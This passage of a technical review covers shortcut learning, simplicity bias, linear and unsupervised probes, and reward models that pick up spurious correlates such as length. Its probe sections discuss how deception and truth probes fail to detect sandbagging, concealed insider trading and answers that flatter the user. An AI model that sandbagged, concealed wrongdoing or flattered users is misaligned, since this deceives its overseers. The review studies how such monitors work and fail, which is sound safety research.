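The second layer of weights creates the gap. In a single layer trained on the same data, each component would grow as du/dt = (s − u)/τ, so both would reach 90% of their final size at the same time, after about 2.3τ.

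The derivation assumes whitened inputs and small starting weights arranged so that the components do not interfere. In simulations, linear networks with small random weights followed nearly the same curves, as did a nonlinear network on the same task. Saxe and colleagues warn that the nonlinear result probably depends on the task.

The result applies only loosely to two features that predict the same label. Whitening removes differences in scale between features, so s is closer to predictivity than to salience. If the only output is a yes-or-no label, there is one component, which combines everything in the input that correlates with the label. The theory better fits networks that output several features at once, such as those in which Lampinen and colleagues found that easy features were learned first and explained more variance. The theory also has no competition between components, because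 each grows independently of the others and the network eventually learns them all.

### How the first feature can starve the second

Features that predict the same label compete because the model learns them from the same error. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, a loss of −ln p for each example, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. The training signal from an example is proportional to 1 − p. At the start, p is about 0.5. Once the first feature has raised p to 0.99, 1 − p has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01, so any other feature in that example gets a fiftieth of its initial signal.

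*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. In its example, every input of a class has one feature and only some also have a second, and the common feature slows the learning of the rarer one.

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, define the effect by its result at the end of training. Let s₁ be the strength of feature 1 and z₂* the trained network's response to feature 2. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

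$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)}<0$$

In very wide networks trained with cross-entropy and a penalty on squared weights, strengthening the stronger of two features provably reduces the network's response to the weaker one. The proof assumes that each feature occurs mainly in its own examples, with a slight overlap. In a typical shortcut problem, both features occur in most examples, so the evidence there has to come from experiments.

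In one experiment, a network was trained on points in a plane that formed two classes. At first, only a curved boundary could separate the classes, and the network used both coordinates. After the points were moved slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, the network stopped using the vertical coordinate. Training for longer, penalising large weights and switching to the Adam optimizer did not restore the curved boundary.

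If the vanishing error is the cause, keeping it from vanishing should help. Pezeshki and colleagues replaced the penalty on weights with one on the squared outputs, which discourages extreme confidence. They tested it on the CelebA photographs, where gender is a shortcut for hair colour. Accuracy on the rarest group, blond men, rose from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 95% to 92%. These results came from a variant of the penalty with four settings to tune.

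They also used coloured handwritten digits, where the task was to separate low digits from high ones. When the colours were mostly reversed at test time, the penalty raised accuracy from 24% to 68% by making the network use shape as well as colour. The penalised network had still learned colour, since both it and the standard network got only 9% right when the team removed the digits and left the misleading colours.

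However, this dataset is weak evidence that starvation caused the original failure. Shape matched the training labels only 75% of the time, while colour matched about 85%, so a statistically optimal classifier would also follow colour when the two conflict. The researchers also tuned the penalty on the test conditions. The photographs are better evidence because their intended feature always matches the label.

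### When the late feature is still learned

Starvation is incomplete if the first feature is sometimes wrong. Suppose a network has fully learned a shortcut that agrees with the label with probability λ. The best it can do with the shortcut alone is to give probability λ to the label that the shortcut indicates. The remaining error is 1 − λ on examples where the shortcut is right and λ where it is wrong, so the average signal for learning the intended feature is

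$$\lambda(1-\lambda)+(1-\lambda)\lambda=2\lambda(1-\lambda)$$

Without the shortcut it would be ½. The shortcut therefore multiplies the signal by 4λ(1 − λ), the factor that Qiu and colleagues derive.

| How often the shortcut is right (λ) | Remaining signal for the intended feature |
|---|---|
| 60% | 96% |
| 90% | 36% |
| 99% | 4% |
| 100% | 0% |

Half of the remaining signal comes from the examples where the shortcut is wrong, however rare they are. This helps explain why a few counterexamples can have a large effect.

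Qiu and colleagues tested this on lists of +1s and −1s. In one version, the intended feature was the parity of ten values and the shortcut was the parity of four others. The network had 100 hidden units and received new examples at every step. Even when the shortcut was right 99% of the time, the network eventually learned the intended feature perfectly. The time this took changed little as the correlation rose to a threshold, then increased sharply beyond it. Shortcuts almost as complex as the intended feature also caused delays.

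When the supply of new examples is limited, a network can memorise the exceptions to a shortcut and lose much of the signal that would have taught it the intended feature. This may be why the networks of Shah and colleagues never learned the slabs. Qiu and colleagues likewise found that, on limited datasets, slower learning of the intended feature led to worse final performance. In theory, a small network may also run out of capacity, because units that have learned the shortcut can stop receiving any signal from the intended feature.

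A shortcut that is always right slows the growth of other features but does not necessarily stop it. The formula gives a signal of zero in this case, but a network takes time to become completely confident in the shortcut, and a second feature can grow in the meantime.

A network can still retain the shortcut after learning the intended feature. In the parity experiments, separate groups of units learned the two features. The shortcut stayed decodable when its correlation with the label was high and faded only when the correlation was low, at around λ = 0.6.

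The loss explains why. If the intended feature contributes γ_c to the output and the shortcut γ_s, and φ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability, the average loss is proportional to

$$-\lambda\ln\varphi(\gamma_c+\gamma_s)-(1-\lambda)\ln\varphi(\gamma_c-\gamma_s)$$

With λ = 0.9, the best value of γ_s, the shortcut's contribution, is 2.2 nats before the network learns the intended feature and still 1.1 nats once the intended feature contributes 5 nats. When the two features conflict, the intended feature then outweighs the shortcut by 3.9 nats, so the shortcut lowers the network's confidence but doesn't change its answer. Retraining the last layer on balanced data improves such networks mainly by reducing the weights on the units that encode the shortcut.

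### Regularities in what comes first

*SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) reports that networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using small random batches of examples, start as essentially linear classifiers and become more complex as training continues.

Spectral bias is the tendency to learn low-frequency functions first, which are functions that change gradually as the input changes. Distributional simplicity bias is the tendency to learn simpler statistics of the data first. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) found that networks first use differences between the classes' average inputs, then covariances (how pairs of input values vary together), and only later higher-order statistics. For example, Spanish and English text differ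 in how often individual words occur, which is a difference in averages. Whether a verb agrees with its subject depends on which words occur together, so this theory predicts that a network would learn agreement later.

Language models show a similar progression. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes studies in which a model's predictions first match the frequencies of single words, then of pairs, then of triples.

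But the same paper questions whether this order comes from the learner. Learners may favour whatever patterns occur disproportionately often, and most patterns in the data may have simple statistics, either naturally or because of how people collect the data. The theory of Saxe and colleagues is consistent with this, because a component's strength is summed over training examples and so grows with the component's frequency.

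Synthetic data can separate the two explanations. In the parity task, both features take each of their values equally often, and the shortcut agrees with the label less often than the intended feature does. The network still learns the shortcut first. Qiu and colleagues trace this to the gradient before training begins. If the shortcut is the parity of k values in a list of n, and the intended feature is the parity of m others, the shortcut's signal is larger by a factor of roughly

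$$(2\lambda-1)\,n^{(m-k)/2}$$

With k = 4 and m = 10, the second part is n³, so the learner contributes to the order, at least for parities. How much it contributes in ordinary text and photographs remains open, because simple patterns may also be the common ones there.

### Predicting the finished model from its first epochs

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, analyse the early phase in which a network behaves almost linearly. Let **v**_s and **v**_c be the vectors that represent the shortcut and the intended feature in the input. With balanced classes, their contributions to the output at first grow in the ratio

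$$(2\lambda-1)\,\lVert \mathbf v_s\rVert^2 : \lVert \mathbf v_c\rVert^2$$

This rule has the same form as Fazla and Hashemi's condition for early dominance, with squared lengths in place of the undefined strengths. If both features are perfectly predictive, a difference-of-means probe also follows this rule.

At first the features' raw size matters most, but by the end of the linear phase their size relative to noise becomes important. Let R be the standard deviation of the noise along a feature's direction divided by the feature's length, written R_s for the shortcut and R_c for the intended feature. If few examples contradict the shortcut, the intended feature contributes at most about √2 R_s/R_c to the output on the examples that agree with the shortcut, where the output should be +1 or −1. This limit is about 0.14 when R_s is a tenth of R_c. A least-squares probe makes the same shift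 as its penalty is weakened.

SPARE, a method by Yang and colleagues, uses the order in which a network learns features. It trains a network for one or two epochs (passes through the data), clusters the examples of each class by the network's output, and then trains while sampling from small clusters more often. If the early output mostly reflects the shortcut, the small clusters should contain the examples where the shortcut fails.

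| Dataset | Shortcut | Worst-group accuracy, standard training | Worst-group accuracy, SPARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Colour | 0% | 83% |
| Waterbirds | Background | 63% | 92% |
| CelebA | Gender | 48% | 90% |
| UrbanCars | Background and a nearby object | 28% | 77% |

The improvements are indirect evidence that the early output shows what the finished network would have relied on. Resampling would probably have helped much less if the clusters had reflected something the finished network ignored. On these benchmarks, the researchers chose the epoch using validation images with known shortcuts.

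SPARE was also tested on ImageNet photographs, with no shortcut known in advance. By epoch 8, the clusters showed that the network associated green leaves with insects, and it misclassified many frogs as insects. SPARE raised accuracy on the minority group of frog images from 81% to 92%.

Murali and colleagues made a more direct prediction. Like Shah and colleagues, they joined two images, with the shortcut on top and the intended feature below. The shortcut always agreed with the label. They measured the average prediction depth of each kind of image separately, then trained a ResNet-18 on the joined images and tested it with the top half blanked out.

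| Shortcut (depth) | Intended feature (depth) | Accuracy without the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle photographs (6.8) | Clothing (3.9) | 99% |
| Digits (2.2) | Clothing (3.9) | 51% |
| Vehicle photographs (6.8) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 98% |
| Digits (2.2) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 50% |
| Vehicle photographs (6.8) | Digits (2.2) | 99.5% |
| Japanese characters with a white patch (1.1) | Digits (2.2) | 69% |

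Chance accuracy is 50%. The networks learned the intended feature whenever it had the lower depth, and mostly failed to learn it otherwise. The result for the last pair is less clear, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points over four runs. The team measured depth before testing which feature the networks learned, so the prediction is not circular. But six pairs made from a few kinds of image are a small sample. The test also blanked out the shortcut instead of making it conflict with the intended feature, so a network that scored 99% might still have followed the shortcut if the two halves had disagreed.

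Murali and colleagues then looked for warning signs early in training. They trained a network to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Many patients with the condition already have a chest drain to treat it when the X-ray is taken. The trained network's AUROC was 0.94 when the patients with the condition had drains and 0.74 when they did not. After one epoch, the prediction depths of many images were already concentrated at layers 4 and 40, and these peaks barely changed during the rest of training.

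The depths averaged 53 layers when all the patients with the condition had drains and 75 when none did. Attribution maps also suggested that the early layers were responding to drains and other artefacts, but they are less convincing because such maps are unreliable evidence of what a network has learned. An early peak shows only that the network is using something easy, which could be the intended feature, so Murali and colleagues treat it as suspicious mainly when the task is known to be hard.

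Qiu and colleagues show a case where early detection fails. They used staircase functions, which add products of increasing length (x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + …) and output whether the sum is negative. A network learns such a function one term at a time, so it starts learning the intended feature before it has finished learning the shortcut.

Qiu and colleagues tested SPARE and another method, which looks for examples that an early model gets wrong. Both worked on the parities. On the staircase functions and a harder set of joined images, the overlap between the selected examples and the true exceptions stayed below 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match. Training on the selected examples did not improve worst-group accuracy. Qiu and colleagues argue that common benchmarks hide this problem because their shortcuts are much simpler than the intended features. Early training may therefore predict reliance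 best when the features differ enough in simplicity for other measures to predict it too.

### Changing the optimizer

Learning order also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares SGD with Muon, an optimizer used to train models such as DeepSeek-V4. SGD moves the weights furthest in the directions where the gradient is largest. Muon breaks each update matrix into independent directions and makes their sizes roughly equal.

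In the two-layer linear network, a simplified version of Muon replaces the S-shaped growth curve with

$$u(t)=\min(t^2,\,s)$$

where t is measured in units set by the learning rate. Components with strengths of 3 and 1 grow at the same rate until t = 1, when the weak one is complete. The strong one takes until t = 1.7. The weak component therefore finishes first, the opposite of the order under gradient descent.

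To see whether nonlinear networks behave similarly, Dragutinović and colleagues added one bright pixel to each handwritten-digit image, at a position that indicated the digit. The shape and the pixel each predicted the label perfectly. They trained a small convolutional network with each optimizer and tested it every 100 batches on conflict images, in which the pixel indicated a different digit than the shape did.

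The SGD network relied on shape alone for much longer than the Muon network did. At the end of training, the SGD network followed shape more often on conflict images, while the Muon network followed the pixel more often. The SGD network's preference remained stable when training was extended from 10 epochs to 100. Linear probes on the last hidden layer could decode both features throughout training in both networks. So although shape alone was enough to predict every label, the SGD network also learned the pixel, whose growing influence reduced the network's reliance on shape.

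The researchers then varied the pixel's brightness and recorded each network's best accuracy on digits without the pixel. When the pixel was faint, SGD did better than Muon, because shape was the stronger feature and SGD learned it first. When the pixel was bright, SGD learned the pixel first and Muon did better. The same pattern appeared on conflict images when only 90% or 95% of the training images had the pixel.

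The experiments are small and use one artificial task. The best accuracy during training is also a generous measure, because a designer would need images without the shortcut to know when to stop training. But the comparison shows that learners trained on the same data can differ in which of the same two features they rely on, so a salience score computed from the data alone cannot always predict reliance. It also weakens the claim that faint features seldom drive generalization, since an optimizer that equalizes its updates can give a faint feature more influence.

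Muon doesn't do this for every ignored feature. It failed on Yunis's joined digits and photographs. One possible reason is that a single pixel corresponds to one simple direction in the first layer's weights, while recognising a truck requires many weights to change together.

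## Linear probes and low-variance directions

When two features predict a label equally well, a linear probe should put little weight on the one that varies less in the activations. People who build probes may depend on this more than they realise. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, pointed out a family of unintended correlates that ordinary training data do not rule out. Their low variance may be the main reason probes don't rely on them.

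### The XOR puzzle

The XOR of two features a and b is true when exactly one of them is true. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to recognise positive reviews using only film reviews, then tests it on reviews of kitchen equipment.

| a: the review is positive | b: it is about kitchen equipment | a XOR b | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Training |
| Yes | No | Yes | Training |
| No | Yes | Yes | Test |
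| Yes | Yes | No | Test |

In the training rows, a and a XOR b always have the same value, so the probe can fit the labels with either one. In the test rows, they always have opposite values. If the model represents both features linearly and equally strongly, the probe gives them equal weight, and its accuracy on kitchen equipment falls to chance.

The same argument applies to any feature that stays constant in training and changes afterwards. If language models represented the XOR of every pair of features, even a minor change in the data should ruin a probe's accuracy. In practice, probes often transfer to new data fairly well, and their accuracy tends to decline gradually as the new data become less like the training data.

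### How widely models represent XORs

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind had suggested that models often represent such XORs. Marks doubted this and ran experiments to refute it. The texts were statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada" and their negations, with "Alice:" in front of half and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Marks trained logistic probes on the activations of Llama-2-13B at the final full stop.

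The probes recovered XORs with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy in every case Marks tried. One was "begins with Alice" XOR "contains 'not'", which has no natural meaning that the model would need. Marks then split the statements into negated and unnegated groups and subtracted each group's average activations from that group. After this, the probes could no longer recover "contains 'not'", but they could still recover the XOR.

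The baseline for these scores is 75%, not 50%. A linear probe can compute "a or b" from the two basic features alone, and "a or b" matches a XOR b in three of the four combinations.

As a control, Marks shuffled the numbers within each of the model's weight arrays, which erases what the model learned but keeps the weights' basic statistics. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", but the XOR probe no longer beat the 75% baseline. So passing text through a large network is not enough to produce the XOR. It could still be a by-product of useful computations that the model learned.

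Some probes on the shuffled model scored well below 50%, which should not happen on a balanced yes-or-no task. The likely cause was the small dataset, which had about 2,400 training statements for 5,120 dimensions. If most of the statements about India in the training set happen to be true, most of those left for the test set are false, so a probe that learns "India means true" does worse than chance. The problem disappeared in a rerun with 10,000 inputs.

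Attempts to find XORs elsewhere had mixed results. Another researcher used 100,000 Amazon reviews to probe a different language model. The probes detected "Alice" and the review's sentiment with over 90% accuracy, but reached at most 75% on their XOR. In Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, probes beat 75% only in the last layer at one point in training. These checks were quick and informal, but they suggest that readable XORs are common in some models but not universal.

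The number of dimensions also limits how many XORs linear probes can read. There are about 2ⁿ XORs of n features, counting combinations of more than two, and a theorem by Jürgen Forster implies that a space needs at least 2^(n/2) dimensions, give or take one, for linear probes to read them all. With 5,120 dimensions, a model could make all the XORs readable for at most 24 features, so it can represent only a small fraction of the possible XORs.

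### Larger variance as the answer

The proposed solution is that basic features have larger variance than the XORs derived from them. The earlier result for two competing features shows how this protects a difference-of-means probe. If a shifts the activations by ±**a** and a XOR b shifts them by ±**x**, then once b changes, an input for which a is true has an average score of |**a**|² − |**x**|². If all four combinations are equally common, these squared lengths are the variances of the two features. Equal variances give a score of zero, which is the failure that the puzzle predicts. If the XOR's shift is half as long as a's and at right angles to it, the score is 60% of its training value but still has the right sign. If it is a tenth as long, the score is 98% of its training value. (The feature b also moves every test input by the same amount. This can put the probe's threshold in the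 wrong place, but it doesn't change which inputs score higher.)

In Marks's data, the variances had the required order. The first principal component captured "contains 'not'", the third captured "begins with Alice", and their XOR became visible only from about the sixth. A probe trained on the truth of Alice's statements also worked on Bob's.

Whitening can remove this protection, because an XOR with a small shift could then dominate if its direction had very little noise.

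### Why XORs might be fainter

Marks saw no obvious reason for basic features to have more variance. One explanation is interference. A model computes many features with the same components, so it may compute a slightly differently when b is present. For example, one attention head (a component that copies information between words) may help to detect both features, and contribute less to each when both are present. If **m**₁₀ is the average activation when a is true and b is false, and the other averages follow the same pattern, the shift that corresponds to the XOR is

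$$\mathbf x=\tfrac14\,(\mathbf m_{10}+\mathbf m_{01}-\mathbf m_{11}-\mathbf m_{00})$$

**x** is zero if the effects of a and b simply add, so it measures how strongly they interact. This makes a readable XOR less mysterious, because a linear probe can read even a slight interaction if it is consistent and there is little noise. The interaction would also normally be smaller than a and b themselves.

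Shah's other explanation is that basic features are more useful than most XORs for predicting text, so training would give the basic features larger weights. Marks objected that the XORs in the experiments seemed to have no use, so a model that computed them would need some general tendency to combine features, and it would be unclear why that tendency stopped at pairs. Shah replied that it is hard to know what helps to predict the next word, and that a model may need to combine other features with "not" to understand negation. Shah expected both explanations to be partly true, with interference producing most XORs and usefulness making a few of them prominent.

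*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) shows how XORs could arise as by-products. Newgas trained a small network to compute, for every pair of 100 inputs, whether both were active, with three inputs active at a time. The network had too few hidden units to give each pair its own, so each unit contributed to every answer. Reading the same units with different weights gives any other logical function of a pair, including XOR, even though the network was never trained to compute it.

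However, a linear probe needs larger weights to read the XOR. In Newgas's simplified table of how the units respond, the weights for XOR are more than twice as large overall as those for one input alone. A probe with a penalty on large weights would therefore favour the basic feature. This toy network was trained to combine pairs of inputs, so it shows a possible mechanism, but not necessarily the one in language models.

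### Negation as a test case

If the variance explanation is right, a probe should give reversed answers wherever the XOR has the larger variance. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) measured one important case in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia".

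One comparison used two directions in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. The general direction separates true from false statements whether or not they contain "not". The polarity direction also separates ordinary statements, but it gives reversed answers for negated ones, so it tracks truth XOR negation. The shares below are fractions of the variance related to truth.

| Layer | General truth direction | Polarity direction | Ordinary-statement probe on negated statements |
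|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 10% | about 38% | AUROC near 0, almost fully reversed |
| 12 | about 33% | about 33% | In transition |
| Middle layers onwards | Larger | Smaller | Transfers well |

The probe was almost perfect on ordinary statements from layer 4, so its training accuracy did not reveal the problem. This is one of the few studies to measure the salience of both candidate correlates, and the probe relied on the more salient one. That match explains the failure well but is not a prediction, because Poulis and colleagues measured the variances on the same kinds of statements on which the probe failed.

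The case also makes it harder to say which features are "basic". If c is a XOR b, then a is also b XOR c, so logic alone doesn't determine which of the three is derived. Here, truth XOR negation is equivalent to whether the city and the country belong together. Early layers could plausibly detect that by association, and later layers could combine it with "not" to compute whether the statement is true. If so, truth is the derived feature, yet it has more variance than the feature it was computed from. That would contradict a rule that derived features always have less variance, but it would fit well with Shah's view that useful ones become prominent.

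### Probes without labels

An unsupervised probe has no labels to rule out any feature, so it depends on salience even more. The best-known method is contrast-consistent search, or CCS, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced to find out what a model knows without asking it. The researcher completes each question in two ways, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for both. Subtracting the average for each ending removes most of the difference between the words "Yes" and "No". The method then trains a probe to give each version a probability of being true, written p⁺ and p⁻, by minimising

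$$\bigl[p^+-(1-p^-)\bigr]^2+\min\{p^+,\,p^-\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for contradictory answers. The second term rewards confidence, which rules out answering 0.5 to everything. The hope was that few features other than truth would meet both conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that a probe can minimise the contrast-consistent search (CCS) loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the question. For example, a probe can set p⁺, its output when the question is answered "yes", to 1 and p⁻, its output when the answer is "no", to 0 for questions that mention an animal, and do the reverse for the rest. The consistency and confidence terms of the loss are then both zero. The loss therefore does not determine which feature the probe finds, which depends on the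 model, the prompt and the training method.

One experiment tested unsupervised probes on film reviews, where the correct answer was whether the review was positive. Each prompt ended with a distractor, either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. With activations from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the probes' accuracy on sentiment fell to chance. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

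A linear probe can do this only if the model represents the XOR of the added word and the proposed answer, because the probe has to reverse its output when the answer changes from "positive" to "negative". This requirement made Marks doubt the result and led to the XOR experiments.

The distractor can also be a stated opinion. When the prompt included "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random, the probes predicted Alice's opinion. In T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was similarly clear only when Alice stated the opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may have detected only which word, "positive" or "negative", appeared twice, rather than what Alice believed.

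In a subtler version, Alice disliked capitalism, so in the examples she misclassified texts about companies and classified all others correctly. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer. Two other unsupervised methods mostly gave the correct one.

One of those methods takes the difference between the two activations for each question and uses the first principal component of these differences as the probe. That component is by definition the direction with the most variance, so the method's failures are little evidence of whether salience predicts what a learner does. CCS does not explicitly select for variance, yet the two methods' predictions agreed more often than their accuracies alone would explain. Farquhar and colleagues judged which feature was more prominent from plots of the top three components and did not report a separate number for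 each feature. Probes trained with the correct labels worked well in all their experiments, so the activations still contained the answer.

### Salience inferred from failure

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested more methods on more realistic distractors, some using no labels and others using labels from an easier task. Llama 3.1 8B had to identify which of two solutions to a maths problem was correct. One solution, chosen at random, had an added feature.

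| Added feature | Change in accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
| A character in the prompt agrees with the solution | Fell by more than 10 percentage points |
| Extra punctuation | Within 5 points |
| Past or future tense | Within 2 points |

They also used political statements that varied in both accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, every method except those that combined many principal components tracked political leaning more closely than accuracy. In another dataset, even when the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, most methods tracked toxicity at least as well as explicitness.

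Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement, political leaning and toxicity are more salient to the model than the features they displaced. This explanation is plausible, but it is circular until someone measures salience separately. The ordering of the maths distractors fits the idea that salience is graded, since the two weaker ones did little harm.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) uses the word "salient" in a different sense. One experiment asks a model which of two poems is better, where the poem counted as better always contains the word "sun". The unsupervised method did no better than guessing, which the paper explains by saying that this preference is not salient to the model. The word is presumably easy to detect, but it isn't connected to the model's idea of a good poem. This sense of "salient" is closer to relevance than to salience as a property of the representation.

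### Truth and deception probes on new data

Labels rule out distractors that vary independently of the answer, but not those that correlate with it throughout the training data. Earlier work by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that truth probes fail on negated statements. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Marks and Max Tegmark took such failures as a sign that the probes may have found correlates of truth instead of truth. Measurements by Poulis and colleagues support that explanation for negation, but the evidence is weaker for most other failures.

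Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of truth, such as empirical facts, logical inferences and facts about fictional worlds. A probe trained on one kind generally worked on the others. But the probes did little better than chance (AUROC of about 0.55) when the model changed its answer to agree with the user, or when it was prompted to play a dishonest person. In the second case, a true statement counted as a lie because it broke the user's expectation.

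The second situation is a conflict case, since factual truth and honesty towards the user agree in the training data but differ in the test. A probe for factual truth should give reversed answers here, and one for honesty should give correct ones. A score near chance fits neither, though a mixture of the two could produce it. Ying and colleagues did not measure the salience of either feature, so the result does not show that the probe relied on the more salient one.

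A probe trained on all the datasets together worked on each of them, so a general direction existed, but training on the narrower datasets had not produced it. Further training of the model also affects how well probes generalize. Probes trained on facts detected lies told to please the user with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in their chat versions.

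Ying and colleagues do measure how much variance matters to transfer in general. They compare two probes' weights, w_A and w_B, using the covariance Σ of the test activations:

$$\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}}$$

This similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, against 56% for the ordinary cosine, which treats all directions alike. Two probes can therefore differ greatly in directions where the activations barely vary and still give the same answers. But the similarity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so it is unsurprising that a probe does well when its scores match those of a probe trained for the test. Calculating it also requires labelled test data. It therefore describes transfer very well but doesn't predict which correlate a new probe will use.

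Other probe failures have no identified rival. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) finds that probes for correct medical answers still work when the style of language changes but fail on negation, and that their performance drops most on a different collection of exam questions. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that truth probes get worse when a statement's presentation changes superficially, and attributes this to the changed statements not resembling the model's training data.

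*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studies probes that predict whether a model's own answer is correct. Probes trained on some tasks fail on new ones, even though probes trained on the new tasks do well, so the relationship between correctness and the activations seems to change between tasks. Large interactions between correctness and task type would produce this pattern, as in the XOR puzzle, and so would separate representations of correctness for each task. None of the three measures the salience of a competing feature.

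### A deception probe with measured variance

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, come closest to measuring salience in a realistic failure. They trained a deception probe on Llama-3.1-8B using role-play scenarios in which the model may lie, then tested it on a simulated trader reporting or concealing insider trading and on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

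To see which directions transfer, they took the 100 principal components of the training activations with the most variance. They then added components one at a time, always choosing the one that most improved accuracy on the new task. The probe's weights still came only from the role-playing data.

| Test | AUROC, all activations | AUROC, selected components | Selected components among the 12 with the most variance |
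|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading report | 0.706 | 0.929 | 2 of 13 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.832 | 1 of 15 |

By contrast, 10 of the 15 components with the most influence on the original probe were among the 12 highest-variance components. Using the same number of highest-variance components instead of the selected ones gave much worse results on both tasks. The original probe had therefore relied mainly on high-variance directions, while most of the directions that transferred had lower variance.

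To interpret the high-variance directions, Yoo and Skapars gave a language model the texts with the highest and lowest values on each component and asked it to describe the difference. The model described the most influential component as a contrast between denial and admission that relied heavily on cues such as an explicit "No". Selecting components by how general their descriptions sounded, without any labels from the new tasks, raised the AUROC to 0.881 for the trading report but only to 0.662 for sandbagging.

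This result is consistent with the probe having followed salient surface correlates, but it does not show that their variance was the cause. The selection used labels from the new tasks, so it shows what a probe could achieve rather than what a designer could expect. The training set also had only 59 honest and 172 deceptive responses, and so few examples make it hard to estimate weights for low-variance directions even if no correlate competes with them. Rescaling all 100 components to equal variance and retraining the probe would help separate these explanations. If the retrained probe used the components that transfer, their low variance would explain its earlier failure. If it did not, the training data probably contain too little evidence to identify those components.

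## What reward models pick up from preference data

A reward model learns from people's choices between answers, and those choices correlate with many properties besides quality. Longer answers, answers with headings and lists, and answers that agree with the user may be chosen more often. The reward model could rely on any of these correlates instead of quality. Developers often train other models to maximise its scores.

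A reward model can favour long answers for two reasons. One is data correlation, meaning that people chose the longer answer often enough in the training data to justify the preference. The other is excess reliance, meaning that the model relies on length more than the data justify, which is like the shortcut bias that Hermann and colleagues measure. Only excess reliance is evidence about salience, and most published measurements cannot distinguish it from data correlation.

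### Fitting scores to pairs of answers

For a prompt x, call the chosen answer y⁺, the rejected one y⁻, and the reward model's score for an answer r. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, the probability of this choice is

$$P(y^+\succ y^-\mid x)=\sigma\bigl(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, summed over all the pairs:

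$$\mathcal L=-\sum_i \ln \sigma\bigl(r(x_i,y_i^+)-r(x_i,y_i^-)\bigr)$$

If the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 nats higher than the rejected one, it gives that choice a probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores the chosen answer 2 nats lower, the loss is 2.13.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. If every answer in a dataset is polite, the data contain no information about whether people like politeness.

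A typical reward model scores a response with a weighted sum of its last layer's activations, r = w·φ. The difference in score between the chosen and rejected responses is w·(φ⁺ − φ⁻), so the weights w act as a linear probe on differences in activations. Like other probes trained from zero weights, this one at first relies most on features that change the activations a lot and are consistently associated with being chosen. Developers usually fine-tune the rest of the network too, which can change how much each feature affects the activations.

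### How length can stand in for quality

Suppose raters compare 400 pairs of answers, and the better answer is also the longer one in 300 of them. The raters ignore length and choose the better answer 70% of the time.

| | Pairs | Better answer chosen | Longer answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer is longer | 300 | 210 | 210 |
| Better answer is shorter | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Total | 400 | 280 | 240 |

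The longer answer wins 60% of the time even though nobody cares about length. Formatting can likewise be a proxy for quality if careful writers also use headings, and so can agreement with the user if users are usually right.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, derive how much weight a linear model should give each feature when the differences in score are small. They study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but under their assumptions it reduces to the same kind of logistic regression. Let μ be the average difference in each feature between chosen and rejected answers, and let S contain the average products of those differences. The best weights for a reward model are then w = 2S⁻¹μ. With one quality feature q and one length feature ℓ,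 the weight on length is

$$w_\ell=\frac{2\,(S_{qq}\,\mu_\ell-S_{q\ell}\,\mu_q)}{S_{qq}S_{\ell\ell}-S_{q\ell}^2}$$

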